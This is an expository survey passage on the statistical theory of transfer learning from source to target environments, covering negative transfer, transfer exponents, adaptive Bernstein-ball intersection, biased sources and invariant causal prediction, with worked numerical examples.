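Source data can also be misleading. In the frost example, suppose temperature readings are spread evenly between −10 and 10 degrees. At the target station, frost occurs when the thermometer reads below 0. The source station's thermometer reads 4 degrees too high, so frost there occurs below a reading of 4. If the target data narrow the threshold to between −1 and 1, the threshold in that range that best fits the source data is 1, however much source data there is. At the target station, 1 is tied with −1 as the least accurate threshold in the range.

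Even then, as long as C₂ is at most C₁, the guarantee never exceeds min{ε_T, ω(ε_S)}. This protects the learner against negative transfer, in which adding source data produces a worse predictor than using the target data alone. The protection applies only to the guarantee, so on a particular sample the target data alone may still give the better predictor.

A simpler procedure achieves the same limit, min{ε_T, ω(ε_S)}, with weaker confidence sets. Each set must contain every hypothesis whose true risk is no higher than that of the measured best one, and slightly more. Bernstein balls with a large enough constant satisfy this. If the source and target sets don't intersect, the learner outputs the hypothesis with the lowest measured target error. This is safe because every hypothesis that the source data strongly support is worse in the target. But in the example with A and E, it guarantees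 only 0.10, since it ignores what the source data show about the variants of shape.

### When combining the data cannot improve the guarantee

Combining the data sets gives a better guarantee only if each rules out hypotheses that the other leaves in. Hanneke and Kpotufe show exactly when the strong modulus offers no improvement for any pair of accuracies. Their condition has two parts, separated by the upper pivot, their term for the largest target excess risk among source-optimal hypotheses.

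Above the upper pivot, source and target risks must rise and fall together, at least along a sufficiently dense part of the class. Below it, the order must be reversed, so that among the hypotheses allowed by the target, those with the lowest source risk have the highest target risk. The frost rules meet both conditions, because raising the threshold above 4 increases risk at both stations, while raising it from 0 to 4 lowers risk at the source and increases it at the target.

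The guarantee also doesn't improve when the loss is convex and continuous in the prediction and the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Suppose the source data can't rule out some rule h whose target excess risk is above ε_T. If we start from a rule that both data sets allow and gradually blend in h, then by convexity the source data can't rule out any of the blends. The target excess risk changes continuously as we blend, so one blend has a target excess risk of exactly ε_T. Neither data set can rule out this blend, so the guarantee is still ε_T.

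A regression example from the same paper shows how much the hypothesis class matters. The inputs are two features, x₁ and x₂, and the label is x₁ plus noise. In the source the two features are always equal, and in the target they are independent with variance 1. Suppose each rule multiplies a single feature by a coefficient c. The rules cx₁ have excess risk (1 − c)² in both environments. The rules cx₂ have the same excess risk in the source but 1 + c² in the target. Any target sample with accuracy better than 1 therefore rules out every rule cx₂, and the source data can then estimate c.

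Now let the class contain all linear rules w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which makes it convex. Every rule with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero excess risk in the source and excess risk 2w₂² in the target. A target accuracy of 0.10 allows w₂ to be as high as 0.22. Source data can't rule out that value, because the resulting rule and the correct one both have zero excess risk there, so the guarantee stays at 0.10 even with unlimited source data. Source data still help by establishing that w₁ + w₂ = 1, which leaves one coefficient instead of two to estimate from the target, but the moduli don't measure this reduction.

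Stronger assumptions about how the environments relate can produce gains that the moduli do not capture. Cai and Pu (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, estimate an unknown smooth curve in the target, assuming that the source's curve differs from it by approximately a polynomial. Their method uses the target data to build a confidence band around the curve, then uses the source data to compute a second estimate that converges faster but is slightly biased. Wherever the second estimate leaves the band, the method moves it to the nearest edge.

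In the best case, the error falls as though the learner had the larger of the two samples and the smoother of the two curves, apart from an added term of 1/n_T, where n_T is the number of target examples. Suppose there is one input, with 100 examples of a target curve of smoothness 2 (roughly, two derivatives) and 10,000 examples of a source curve of smoothness 1/4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, estimating each curve from its own data gives a squared error of about 0.025 for the target and 0.046 for the source. If the two curves differ exactly by a polynomial, combining the samples reduces the target's squared error to about 0.011. The gain disappears once the difference departs from a polynomial by more than about 0.16.

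### Why common methods fall short

Cross-validation trains one classifier on the source and another on the target, then keeps the one that makes fewer errors on held-out target examples. The small size of the target sample limits the precision of this comparison. Hanneke and Kpotufe illustrate this with a single kind of input and two rules, "always yes" and "always no". Suppose 52% of the labels are yes in both environments and source data are unlimited, so the source classifier is "always yes", the correct rule. With 100 target examples for training and 100 for validation, "no" is in the majority in both samples about one time in ten, and cross-validation then chooses "always no" over the correct source classifier.

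Pooling fails when source examples outnumber target examples and their labels conflict. If every label is no in the source and yes in the target, the pooled classifier gets every target example wrong, while training on a few target labels alone would have given the right answer.

Pooling can also fail when one rule is optimal in every environment, as in the example with background-type and shape-type rules. On the 100 target photographs, the background rule is expected to make about 25 more errors than the best shape rule. On the 10,000 source photographs, the two rules have the same expected number of errors. But if they disagree on 10% of the source photographs, and the labels are yes or no, the difference between their error counts there has a standard deviation of about 32. About one time in five, the background rule will by chance make over 25 fewer errors than the shape rule on the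 source photographs, enough to outweigh the target evidence.

Fine-tuning starts from a model trained on the source and adjusts it with target data. In neural networks, this often means keeping the lower layers fixed and training only the upper ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe model it as choosing, from the source's confidence set, the hypothesis with the lowest measured target error. This works if the source and target share an optimal hypothesis. In the two-family case, it also reaches 0.01, because the source set still contains good shape-type rules and the target sample is large enough to reject the background rules. It fails if no hypothesis is good in both environments, because the source set then excludes every rule that is good in the target.

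Lepski-style validation keeps the source classifier unless its error on target data exceeds the target classifier's by more than a margin of about ε_T. The margin prevents the mistake that cross-validation makes, and the method always achieves the better of the two single-source guarantees, up to constants. However, it only compares two finished classifiers. Suppose the source classifier is background, which performs as well as shape in the source, and the target classifier is a mediocre variant of shape. The method correctly rejects background but outputs the mediocre variant, because it never considers shape itself, the only rule that both data sets support.

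The table gives approximate bounds on target excess risk for the two examples, with ε_T = 0.10 and ε_S = 0.01.

| Method | Two families with a common optimal rule | Source A, target E |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pooling | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Lepski-style validation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive intersection | 0.01 | 0.02 |

### Why the worst case does not improve

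A result from Dwork and colleagues seems to contradict these gains. They give the learner m labelled target examples before it requests any source data, and ask how many source labels it still needs to do at most ε worse than the worst benchmark member. In the worst case, it needs essentially as many as it would without the target examples. The number falls only when m reaches the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which is enough to learn from the target alone.

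Their earlier construction does not prove this, because a few target labels are enough to identify the special classifier. That classifier is always right in the target and the 1,000 others are right only half the time, so each labelled target photograph eliminates about half of the remaining others. After 15 photographs, the expected number left is 0.03, so the learner does not need any of the 8,480 source photographs.

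Dwork and colleagues therefore make the target labels noisy. The special classifier misclassifies a fraction 1/2 − 4ε of target examples, and every other classifier misclassifies exactly half (for ε up to 1/8). With ε = 0.01, the error rates are 46% and 50%. On 100 target photographs, the special classifier makes about 46 errors, while the best of the 1,000 others typically makes about 34 by chance. The learner must still identify the special classifier, because every other classifier's error rate is 4 points higher and the slack is only 1 point.

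In the proof, the learner needs information proportional to ln M to pick the special classifier out of a group of M others. A target example provides on the order of ε², and an example from the one source where that group does badly provides on the order of (b − a)²/b. If the target sample is too small to supply enough information, the learner must get a substantial part of it from that source. This is true of every group, so the factor N remains.

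Each example is more informative when the target has no label noise. For this case, Dwork and colleagues use a target in which most examples are the same easy input, on which all candidates agree. For ε = 0.01, only 8% of the examples distinguish between candidates, so it takes about 190 labels to collect 15 useful ones. In this version, the learner still needs source data until m is on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

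A worst-case lower bound shows only that some problems are hard. In the noisy construction with ε = 0.01, every wrong classifier has a target excess risk of 0.04. A target sample with an accuracy of 0.10 can't rule out any of them, so H_T(0.10) is the whole class. In the two-family case, background has a target excess risk of 0.25, so the same sample rules it out. If that risk were 0.08, the sample would keep background, and both the weak and the strong modulus would give a guarantee of 0.08.

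The gain from a small target sample therefore depends on how badly the shortcuts fail in the target. A few labels can rule out a shortcut that fails often, but ruling out one that is only slightly worse than the best rule takes nearly as many labels as learning from the target alone. The adaptive procedure doesn't require knowing in advance which case applies.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove a lower bound based on the strong modulus. They consider all pairs of environments whose strong modulus stays below a given function of the two accuracies. For any learner, some pair in this family makes the learner's expected target excess risk at least a constant fraction of that function. The result holds for every function with the structure that a strong modulus must have, but for general functions the bound doesn't show how the risk grows with the VC dimension.

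## Many source environments of unknown quality

A learner can detect a misleading source with a few labels from the target. If it has hundreds of sources and no target labels, it has to judge the sources by their own data. Even in the most favourable case, where a single hypothesis h* has the lowest risk in every source and in the target, it may learn far more about h* from a limited sample of one source than from an equally large sample of another. An adaptive procedure would use only the data and still do as well as a learner that knew which sources were informative.

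### The transfer exponent

Suppose frost occurs below 0 degrees at every weather station, and the learner has to find this threshold. At the target station, readings are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 degrees, so the rule "frost below t" misclassifies a fraction |t|/20 of them. Readings near 0 are rare at the source station, where the density at temperature x is |x|/100, so the same rule misclassifies only a fraction t²/200 of the readings there. A threshold off by 1 degree therefore has an error of 5% at the target but only 0.5% at the source.

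Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this difference with the transfer exponent. A source has transfer exponent ρ to the target if, for some constant C_ρ, every h in H satisfies

target excess risk of h ≤ C_ρ · (source excess risk of h)^(1/ρ).

In the frost example, |t|/20 is about 0.71 times the square root of t²/200, so the exponent is 2. With an exponent of 1, the target risk shrinks at least in proportion to the source risk. Every source has an exponent of ∞, which promises nothing. (The inequality bounds the weak modulus of the previous section by a power of ε.)

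With a single source, n source examples are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples, ignoring constants. The learner would need 10,000 readings from the source station to replace 100 from the target. If the stations swap roles, ρ becomes 1/2, and 100 evenly spread readings are about as useful as 10,000 from the station that rarely records temperatures near 0.

The exponent can also be small when the older distances between environments are large. Suppose readings are spread evenly from 0 to 2 at the source and from 0 to 1 at the target, with frost below 1/2 at both. No rule's target risk is more than twice its source risk, so the exponent is 1 and source data are about as useful as target data. The older distances suggest that transfer is poor, because some rules have risks that differ by 1/4 between the stations.

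### The best rate with known exponents

Let N sources supply n examples each, and sort them from the lowest exponent to the highest. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a learner that knows the exponents can guarantee an expected target excess risk of about

min over t of (nt)^(−1/((2 − β)ρ̄_t)),

where ρ̄_t is the average exponent of the best t sources and β is the noise exponent of the Bernstein class condition. If all exponents are at least 1, no learner can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. A labelled target sample, if there is one, counts as another source with exponent 1.

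The formula amounts to pooling the best t sources and ignoring the rest. A learner given the order of the exponents has to consider only N of the 2^N possible pools.

Suppose that 100 sources supply 1,000 examples each. Ten have exponent 1, ninety have exponent 3, and β is 0. Pooling only the ten good sources gives a risk of 10,000^(−1/2), or 0.01. Pooling all 100 raises the average exponent to 2.8, and the formula then gives 0.13. Hanneke and Xu quote a sharper bound for a pool of all N sources, in which the best t sources count as nt(t/N)^(1 − β) examples. Under this bound, the ten good sources count as 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, which gives a risk of 0.032, about three times the optimum.

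The ninety poor sources can obscure the evidence from the good ones, just as the 10,000 source photographs could outweigh the 100 target photographs in the previous section. A hypothesis with an excess risk of 0.01 makes about 100 more errors than h* on the 10,000 good examples, but the other 90,000 examples can add chance variation with a standard deviation of up to 300 errors.

When β is 1, this problem disappears and pooling is nearly optimal. A source is then uninformative about a hypothesis only if the hypothesis rarely disagrees with h* on that source, and examples where the two agree add no variation to the comparison.

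The best set of environments to pool also depends on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct two environments with the same h* and β = 0, with 100 examples from the target and 80,000 from the source. The pooled classifier has an expected excess risk of at least 1/4 in the target, whereas training on the 100 target examples alone gives a risk on the order of 0.1. If the source were the target, the pooled classifier would do well. A single classifier trained on all the data can therefore perform badly in some environments even when one hypothesis is best for all of them.

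### The Bernstein-ball algorithm

*Intersection of Bernstein Balls*, the algorithm by Hanneke and Xu, tries to benefit from good sources without knowing which they are.

1. The learner starts with N data sets of n examples each, the class H, the constant C₀ and the total failure probability δ.
2. It gives source number t the failure probability δ_t = δ/(6t²), so the total stays below δ for any number of sources.
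3. It finds ĥ_t, the hypothesis with the lowest measured error on source t.
4. It forms the Bernstein ball H_t around ĥ_t, with failure probability δ_t.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for every source, it outputs any hypothesis that belongs to all N balls.

The published listing includes the transfer exponents and noise parameters among the inputs, but no step uses them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains h*, so the intersection isn't empty. Any hypothesis the learner picks from the intersection is also in the ball of the most informative source, so the learner gets that source's guarantee without having to identify the source.

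Hanneke and Xu apply this argument to any collection in which one source has exponent 1 and all the others have exponent ∞. The algorithm's expected target excess risk is then on the order of √(ln N/n), compared with √(1/n) for the best learner that knows the exponents. The price of not knowing them is a factor of √(ln N), which is about 2.6 for 1,000 sources and 3.7 for a million. (The proof's full bound also contains d ln(n/d)/n under the root, so the short form fits best when N grows at least as fast as some power of n.)

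### One clean source among many

The rules "always yes" and "always no" from the previous section also show why intersecting can work better than pooling. In one clean source, which the target resembles, more than half of the labels are yes. In all the other sources, the labels are fair coin flips. "Always yes" is optimal everywhere, because the two rules tie in the coin-flip sources.

If the share of yes labels in the clean source stays a fixed distance above one half, and N is a large enough constant multiple of n, the pool's expected excess risk stays above some constant as n grows. Hanneke and Xu prove that under the same conditions, their algorithm's expected excess risk falls at least as fast as 1/n.

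Suppose 60% of the labels in the clean source are yes and every source supplies 2,000 examples. The table uses near-optimal sets, which have explicit constants, and splits a failure probability of 0.05 equally among the sources.

| Coin-flip sources | Pool chooses "no" | Margin for each set | Intersection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 8.2 points | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 19% | 9.5 points | about 0.1% |
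| 1,000 | 39% | 10.6 points | about 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 11.7 points | about 0.1% |

The clean source is expected to add 400 more yes labels than no labels to the pool, however many other sources there are. The coin flips add a chance difference whose standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of flips. With 1,000 coin-flip sources, the standard deviation is about 1,400, so chance can easily erase the lead of 400.

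A coin-flip source almost always keeps both rules, so it rarely changes the intersection. The clean source removes "no" because that rule's measured error there is about 20 points higher than the other rule's, well above the margin. Adding sources weakens the intersection only slightly, since the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

The intersection loses its advantage when every source provides only weak evidence. Suppose there are 100 sources, each with 51% yes labels. The 2-point gap is far below the margin, so both rules are likely to remain in every source's confidence set, and the learner has to guess between them. Pooling the sources gives 200,000 labels, with an expected lead of 4,000 for yes and a standard deviation of only about 450, so a learner that uses the pooled data is almost certain to choose correctly.

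### When the data do not reveal the good sources

A weaker clean source is harder to find. Suppose it has 53.4% yes labels, again with 2,000 examples. Its expected lead for yes is 136, so a learner told which source is clean will almost always choose correctly. But about one coin-flip source in 800 has a lead at least that large for yes by chance, and just as many have one for no. With 10,000 coin-flip sources, about a dozen will have such a lead for yes and about a dozen for no.

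Hanneke and Xu prove a general version. They make the clean source just strong enough that a learner that knows which source is clean errs with probability at most p. With at least p^(−8) sources, or 100 million for p = 0.1, any learner without that knowledge errs with probability at least 14.6%. The required number of sources doesn't grow with n, because the proof uses a weaker clean source when n is larger. But this result alone doesn't rule out adaptation, since the best worst-case rate for these exponents is of the same order as the excess risk of the wrong rule.

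Hanneke and Kpotufe's no-free-lunch theorem rules this out. For any β below 1, suppose each source supplies fewer than 2/β − 1 examples and there are enough sources. Then for every learner that sees only the data, some collection of environments keeps the learner's expected target excess risk at or above the order of n_T^(−1/(2 − β)), where n_T is the number of target examples. The target sample alone gives this rate, so the sources guarantee no improvement in rate. In these collections, a learner that also knows how the sources rank can make its risk arbitrarily small, given enough sources.

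The proof hides clean sources among noisy ones that look clean by chance. Suppose there are ten clean sources and a million noisy ones, with two examples each. The clean sources supply only photographs on which two candidate rules disagree, always with the correct label, "yes". In the noisy sources, the rules disagree on only 2% of the photographs, and the labels on those are nearly equally likely to be "yes" or "no". About 100 noisy sources will supply two such photographs both labelled "yes", and about 100 will supply two both labelled "no". On average, then, 110 seemingly clean sources will favor "yes" and 100 will favor "no". The difference has a standard deviation of about 14, so the sources favoring "no" will outnumber those favoring "yes" about a quarter of the time.

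Each additional example per source makes such imitations rarer, so the construction needs exponentially many noisy sources. It stops working when the number of examples per source, n, reaches 2/β − 1. When β is 1/2, the theorem covers at most two examples per source, and its proof for two requires about 2^90 noisy sources, ignoring a constant. When β is 0.1, the theorem covers up to 18 examples per source. Hanneke and Kpotufe suggested that larger samples might let the learner compare and rank the sources.

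### Fair and noisy sources

Hanneke and Xu show that larger samples are not always enough. They remove the limit on n by replacing the clean sources with "fair" ones, which are nearly as uninformative as the noisy sources. Only two rules are possible, and they disagree on a single kind of input. The target is identical to a fair source, and the learner has no target data. The table shows the construction for β = 1/2, C_β = 2, ten examples per source and ten billion sources, which is the fewest sources the theorem allows for these values.

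| | Fair source | Noisy source |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the rules disagree | 2% | 0.043% |
| Labels on those inputs that agree with h* | 50.25% | 50.005% |
| Excess risk of the wrong rule | 0.0001 | 0.00000005 |
| Number of sources | 4.6 million | the rest |

A learner that knows which sources are fair can pool their 46 million examples. About 930,000 of these distinguish the rules, and among them correct labels outnumber incorrect ones by an average of 4,600, with a standard deviation of about 960. The learner therefore chooses the wrong rule less than once in a million times.

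Pooling all ten billion sources increases the expected lead to 9,300 but also increases the standard deviation to 6,600, so pooling yields the wrong rule about 8% of the time.

The learner can't just discard the noisy sources, because most sources of either kind supply no example that distinguishes the rules. Of those that supply exactly one, 98% are noisy. Sources with two or more are almost evenly split between fair and noisy, but they contain only about 320,000 useful examples in total. Among these examples, correct labels are expected to outnumber incorrect ones by 790, with a standard deviation of 570, which leaves considerable doubt. The learner can't identify the fair sources by checking their labels either, because ten examples aren't enough to distinguish 50.25% accuracy from 50.005%.

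The theorem states that for any n and any β strictly between 0 and 1, every learner that sees only the data has an expected excess risk of at least order (n√N)^(−1/(2 − β)) if N is at least n^(nβ/(1 − β)). This is the full excess risk of the wrong rule in a fair source, so the learner's chance of choosing that rule stays above some constant. Knowing the exponents lowers the best rate by a factor of at least n^(nβ/(2(2 − β)²)), or about 13 in the example, ignoring constants.

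Intersecting the sources' Bernstein balls would not help here, because ten examples are too few for any source to exclude either rule. The simple pool is nearly the best adaptive procedure for this construction. Hanneke and Xu show that when N is at its minimum, the pool's risk matches their lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

More data may still help a given collection of sources, despite this result. For each number n of examples per source, the theorem provides a difficult collection, but the number of sources it requires grows extremely fast with n. With 100 examples per source, it requires 10^200 sources when β = 1/2 and about 10^22 when β = 0.1. If the number of sources is fixed, the theorem stops applying once each source has enough examples.

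### What a ranking restores

A learner that knows the order of the sources, from most to least informative about the target, can achieve the best rate without knowing the values of the exponents or of β.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure starts with the best source alone, then pools the best two, the best three, and so on. It forms a Bernstein ball for each pool and outputs any hypothesis that belongs to all the balls. Since h* is optimal in every source, it is also optimal in every pool, and with high probability all the balls contain it. The output lies in the best pool's ball, so it has that pool's guarantee, even though the learner never finds out which pool is best. In the example with ten good sources out of 100, the tenth ball gives the rate of 0.01.

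Without a ranking, the learner could try the same thing with every pool. The union bound would then have to cover 2^N pools, which adds about N ln 2 to the complexity of the class. For a pool of t sources, the complexity term would be at least N ln 2/(nt). Since t is at most N, this is never below ln 2/n, so larger pools would be almost no better than a single source.

The ranking doesn't have to be exact. It mainly has to place the right sources before the best cut-off, so mistakes within the good group or within the poor group do no harm. If the learner misorders only sources whose exponents differ by at most a small ε, the average exponent in the guarantee rises by at most ε. When environments drift slowly over time, ranking the sources by date, newest first, may be suitable.

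### Biased sources

So far, every source has favoured the same hypothesis. *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Chakraborty and Maity, 2026) studies sources that favour different answers. The learner estimates a vector of d numbers, such as the average results of d medical tests in the target population. The true vector in source k is within distance h_k of the target's. More data from a source make its estimate more precise but don't remove the bias caused by this difference.

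A learner that knows the limits h_k can choose the set S of environments, always including the target, that minimises

dτ²/N_S + h_S².

Here N_S is the total number of examples in S, h_S is the largest bias limit in S, and τ measures the noise. Adding a source reduces the first term but may increase the second. Chakraborty and Maity show that this minimum is the best possible mean squared error, up to constants. For each learner that doesn't know the bias limits, they consider the worst-case ratio of its error to this minimum. They define the cost of adaptation as the smallest such ratio that any of these learners can achieve.

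With one source, the penalty is at most logarithmic. With any fixed number of sources that is two or more, it is on the order of the larger of n/(dn₀) and 1, where n₀ is the number of target examples and n is the number from each source.

A one-dimensional example shows how not knowing which source matches the target adds error. One source has mean 0 and the other has mean 0.05, and the target shares the mean of one of them. Let τ be 1, n₀ be 100 and n be 10,000. The learner can estimate each source's mean to within about 0.01, but the average of the target sample has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the learner chooses the source whose mean is closer to that average, it is wrong about 40% of the time.

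The learner can do better by answering with the midpoint, 0.025, which has a squared error of about 0.0006. A learner that knows which source is unbiased has a squared error of about 0.0001. With a million examples from each source, the informed learner's error falls to 0.000001, while the midpoint's error stays the same. The gap between the two errors widens because the extra source data locate the two candidate means more precisely but don't show which one belongs to the target.

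Not knowing which source is better increases the error less in higher dimensions, because choosing between two sources depends on only one direction, whereas the informed learner has to estimate all d coordinates. With d = 100, n₀ = 100 and n = 10,000, the informed learner's error is already about as large as the error from confusing the sources, so not knowing which is better increases the error by at most a constant factor.

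A ranking of the sources by bias also solves most of this problem, again through an intersection. The learner averages the target with the first source, then with the first two, and so on, weighting each environment by its sample size. It draws a confidence ball around the target estimate and each average. When the balls no longer share a point, the newest source is too biased to include, so the learner stops and outputs the previous average. A large bias moves the average out of the earlier balls, while a bias too small to do so adds little error. Chakraborty and Maity prove that this procedure reduces the penalty to a logarithmic factor.

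The same procedure can estimate a smooth curve at one point from noisy measurements nearby. Each measurement is a source with one example, and the sources are ranked by their distance from the point. The learner can then choose how many neighbours to average without knowing how smooth the curve is. When no ranking is available, Chakraborty and Maity reduce the added error by assuming that the sources form clusters or that the harmful sources are far enough from the target for a test to detect them.

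### The unknown best adaptive rate

No one knows the best rate an adaptive learner can guarantee when all environments share h*, or which algorithm achieves it. Hanneke and Xu pose both questions as an open problem. If the number of sources grows no faster than a power of ln n, pooling is nearly optimal. For exponents of at least 1, pooling's guarantee is at most about √N times the best one, ignoring logarithms, which is a factor of 2.2 for five sources. The impossibility proofs for β strictly between 0 and 1 need exponentially many sources. Hanneke and Xu ask whether adaptation becomes impossible once the number of sources reaches some threshold polynomial in n.

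The corresponding gap is narrower for biased sources. Ignoring constants, with d = 100 and equal sample sizes everywhere, adaptation is possible with up to about 10 sources and impossible with far more than 100. It is unknown whether adaptation is possible between those numbers.

When the sources share h*, a learner can at least combine the strengths of the two simple methods by intersecting the N individual Bernstein balls with one more ball, computed from the pooled data. With high probability this ball also contains h*, and any hypothesis in it satisfies the pooled guarantee up to constants. The output then does well both when one source is clean and when all the sources are equally weak.

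Problems between these extremes remain difficult. Suppose that ten sources have 53% yes labels and 10,000 others are coin flips, with 2,000 examples from each. A learner that knows which sources are the ten can pool them and will almost certainly choose "yes". Without that knowledge, a learner that pools all the sources chooses "no" about 39% of the time, and none of the ten is likely to exclude "no" by itself. Adding the ball for the full pool to the intersection therefore doesn't solve this case.

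## Testing for invariance: invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization

All the procedures so far keep a hypothesis because its error is low. Related methods keep a hypothesis if its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, even if that relation is weak, so a rule that is right 60% of the time everywhere could pass. Background would fail, because it is right for 98% of the photographs from A but only 70% of those from E.

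A low error doesn't guarantee invariance either. Suppose the animals are all cows or camels, and a classifier based on shape mislabels 10% of cows as camels and 10% of camels as cows in every source. If half the animals in a source are cows, 90% of the photographs labeled "cow" show one, but if a tenth are cows, 50% do. The error is 10% in both sources, but the probability of a cow given the classifier's label changes, so shape is not invariant.

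### The hypothesis and the procedure

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use invariance to search for causes. An outcome Y, such as a crop's yield, depends on some of p measured variables, and the learner wants to know which. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), assumes that some set S* of the variables satisfies

Y = Xγ* + ε

in every environment. The coefficients γ* are the same everywhere and are nonzero only for variables in S*. The noise ε is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every environment. The variables themselves can have any distribution, which may differ between environments.

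The direct causes of Y form such a set if they determine Y through a linear equation, no hidden variable interferes, and the environments differ only through changes to variables other than Y. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), which gives invariant prediction a probabilistic form, traces the underlying idea to econometricians' work on "autonomy" in the 1940s.

The learner proceeds in three steps.

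1. For each subset S of the variables, it tests the null hypothesis that S satisfies the condition above for some coefficients and some noise distribution. The test has level δ, so it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most δ.
2. It accepts every subset that the test does not reject.
3. It outputs Ŝ, the variables that belong to all the accepted subsets.

Invariant causal prediction intersects the sets of variables that pass its test. It doesn't intersect over environments, because each test already uses all of them. The result is a list of causes, not a predictor, and the list may itself fail the test. For example, if the test accepts only {rain} and {fertilizer}, the output is the empty set, which the test rejected.

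### How to test one set

To test whether a set S of variables is invariant, the learner can regress Y on S in each of the N environments and compute a confidence region for the coefficients with failure probability δ/N. It accepts S if all the regions share a point. If S is invariant, the union bound implies that every region contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − δ, so the test rejects S with probability at most δ.

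Peters and colleagues don't use this overlap test, and it isn't very sensitive. Suppose S contains one variable, and its estimated coefficient has standard error σ in each of two environments. At δ = 0.05, the two intervals fail to overlap only when the estimates differ by more than 4.5σ, whereas a direct test of equality rejects when they differ by more than 2.8σ. The overlap test also doesn't detect a change in the noise that leaves the coefficients unchanged.

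*Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) directly tests whether the coefficients are equal, using correlations that language models supply. Peters and colleagues test the coefficients and the noise together. One of their methods leaves out each environment in turn, fits a regression to the others and applies Chow's test to its prediction errors in the omitted environment. A faster, approximate method fits one regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across environments.

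Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, show that Chow's test gains power to detect changes in coefficients more slowly than necessary as the sample size grows. They instead test the coefficients and the noise variance separately and combine the results.

### Why the guarantee needs no correction

With 20 variables, the learner runs about a million tests, and many of them may err. Yet the proof that ICP rarely names a false cause takes one line:

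P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test accepts S*) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the test accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets being intersected, so the output contains only variables in S*. Wrongly accepting another set can only remove variables from the output, and wrongly rejecting one can only add variables that belong to S*. Because only the test of S* has to be correct, ICP can test each subset at the full level δ instead of dividing δ among the subsets.

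Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, obtain the same result one variable at a time. They define each variable's p-value as the largest p-value of any subset that excludes it, and show that ICP selects exactly the variables whose p-value is at most δ. If a variable isn't in S*, then S* is one of the subsets that exclude it, so the variable's p-value is at least that of S*. Every false selection therefore requires the same unlikely event, that the p-value of S* is at most δ.

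### An example with three variables

Suppose a crop's yield is rain + fertilizer + ε, and the farm's income is yield + η, where η stands for prices. All quantities are deviations from their averages. Rain, fertilizer, ε and η are independent and normally distributed, and in the first region each has variance 1. In the second region, some of these variances are 4. The table shows which sets a test would accept if it made no errors.

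| Set of variables | Rain and fertilizer vary more | Only rain varies more | Only prices vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | reject | reject | accept |
| Rain | reject | accept | accept |
| Fertilizer | reject | reject | accept |
| Income | reject | reject | reject |
| Rain, fertilizer | accept | accept | accept |
| Rain, income | reject | accept | reject |
| Fertilizer, income | reject | reject | reject |
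| All three | accept | accept | reject |
| **Output** | **rain, fertilizer** | **rain** | **nothing** |

When rain and fertilizer both vary more, ICP finds both causes. Rain alone fails because a regression on rain leaves fertilizer in the noise, whose variance rises from 2 to 5. The set of all three variables passes, although income is an effect of yield, because prices have the same distribution in both regions. A predictor that uses all three has an error variance of 0.5 in these regions, compared with 1 for rain and fertilizer alone. In a region where the variance of prices is 4, its error variance would rise to 1.25. Intersecting the sets that pass removes income, which avoids this increase.

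When only rain varies more, the output is correct but incomplete because fertilizer can't be distinguished from constant noise. When only prices vary more, yield has the same distribution in both regions, so even the empty set passes and the output is empty.

In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) proves that under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. The smallest invariant set is then the set of direct causes. None of the three comparisons in the table satisfies both conditions.

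Peters and colleagues show that in linear models with normal noise, one experiment on each variable other than Y, changing only that variable, is enough to identify the causes of Y. Sometimes a single experiment is enough. If farmers partly base their use of fertilizer on the rain, an experiment that changes only fertilizer will generally reveal both causes.

ICP can fail because of an exact coincidence, even with a full set of experiments. Peters and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to the farm. Suppose farmers reduce fertilizer by exactly as much as rain exceeds its average, apart from a random error with the same distribution as rain. Yield then equals this error plus ε. Fixing rain at its average doesn't change yield's distribution. Fixing fertilizer at its average replaces the error with rain, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes in all three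 environments, and ICP returns nothing. Fixing fertilizer at any other level would shift the average yield, so the empty set would no longer pass.

### Simulations and real data

Peters and colleagues simulated 100 randomly chosen linear systems with 5 to 40 variables and generated 1,000 data sets from each. Every data set combined 100 to 500 ordinary observations with 100 to 500 from an environment where the noise of some variables had changed. At a 5% significance level, ICP wrongly selected a variable as a cause in at most about 5% of the data sets. Every competing method did so in 40% or more of the data sets from some systems.

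ICP was less dominant at finding the exact set of causes. It had the highest success rate in 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits noise that isn't normally distributed, and 14 for a search method that was given the list of changed variables.

The first real data set covers the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements from ordinary yeast and 1,479 from strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated these two groups as two environments. They divided the deletion strains into three parts so that they could predict a gene's effects without using the strain that lacks it, then used that strain to check the predictions. They counted a predicted effect on another gene as correct if the deletion pushed that gene's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its usual range.

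ICP predicted eight effects that could be checked against the deletions, and six were correct. A random guess is correct 9.2% of the time, so eight independent guesses would include six or more correct ones about once in 70,000 attempts. No competing method got more than two of its top eight effects right. Still, ICP found very few effects among thousands of genes, and its success rate depended on the settings. With a weaker requirement on how well the model fits, 9 of 21 effects were correct.

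Peters and colleagues set the level so that the probability of selecting any false cause would be at most 1%, so even two errors out of eight are more than the theory suggests. Hidden variables or nonlinear effects may have violated the assumptions, and the deletion experiments may also have misclassified some true effects.

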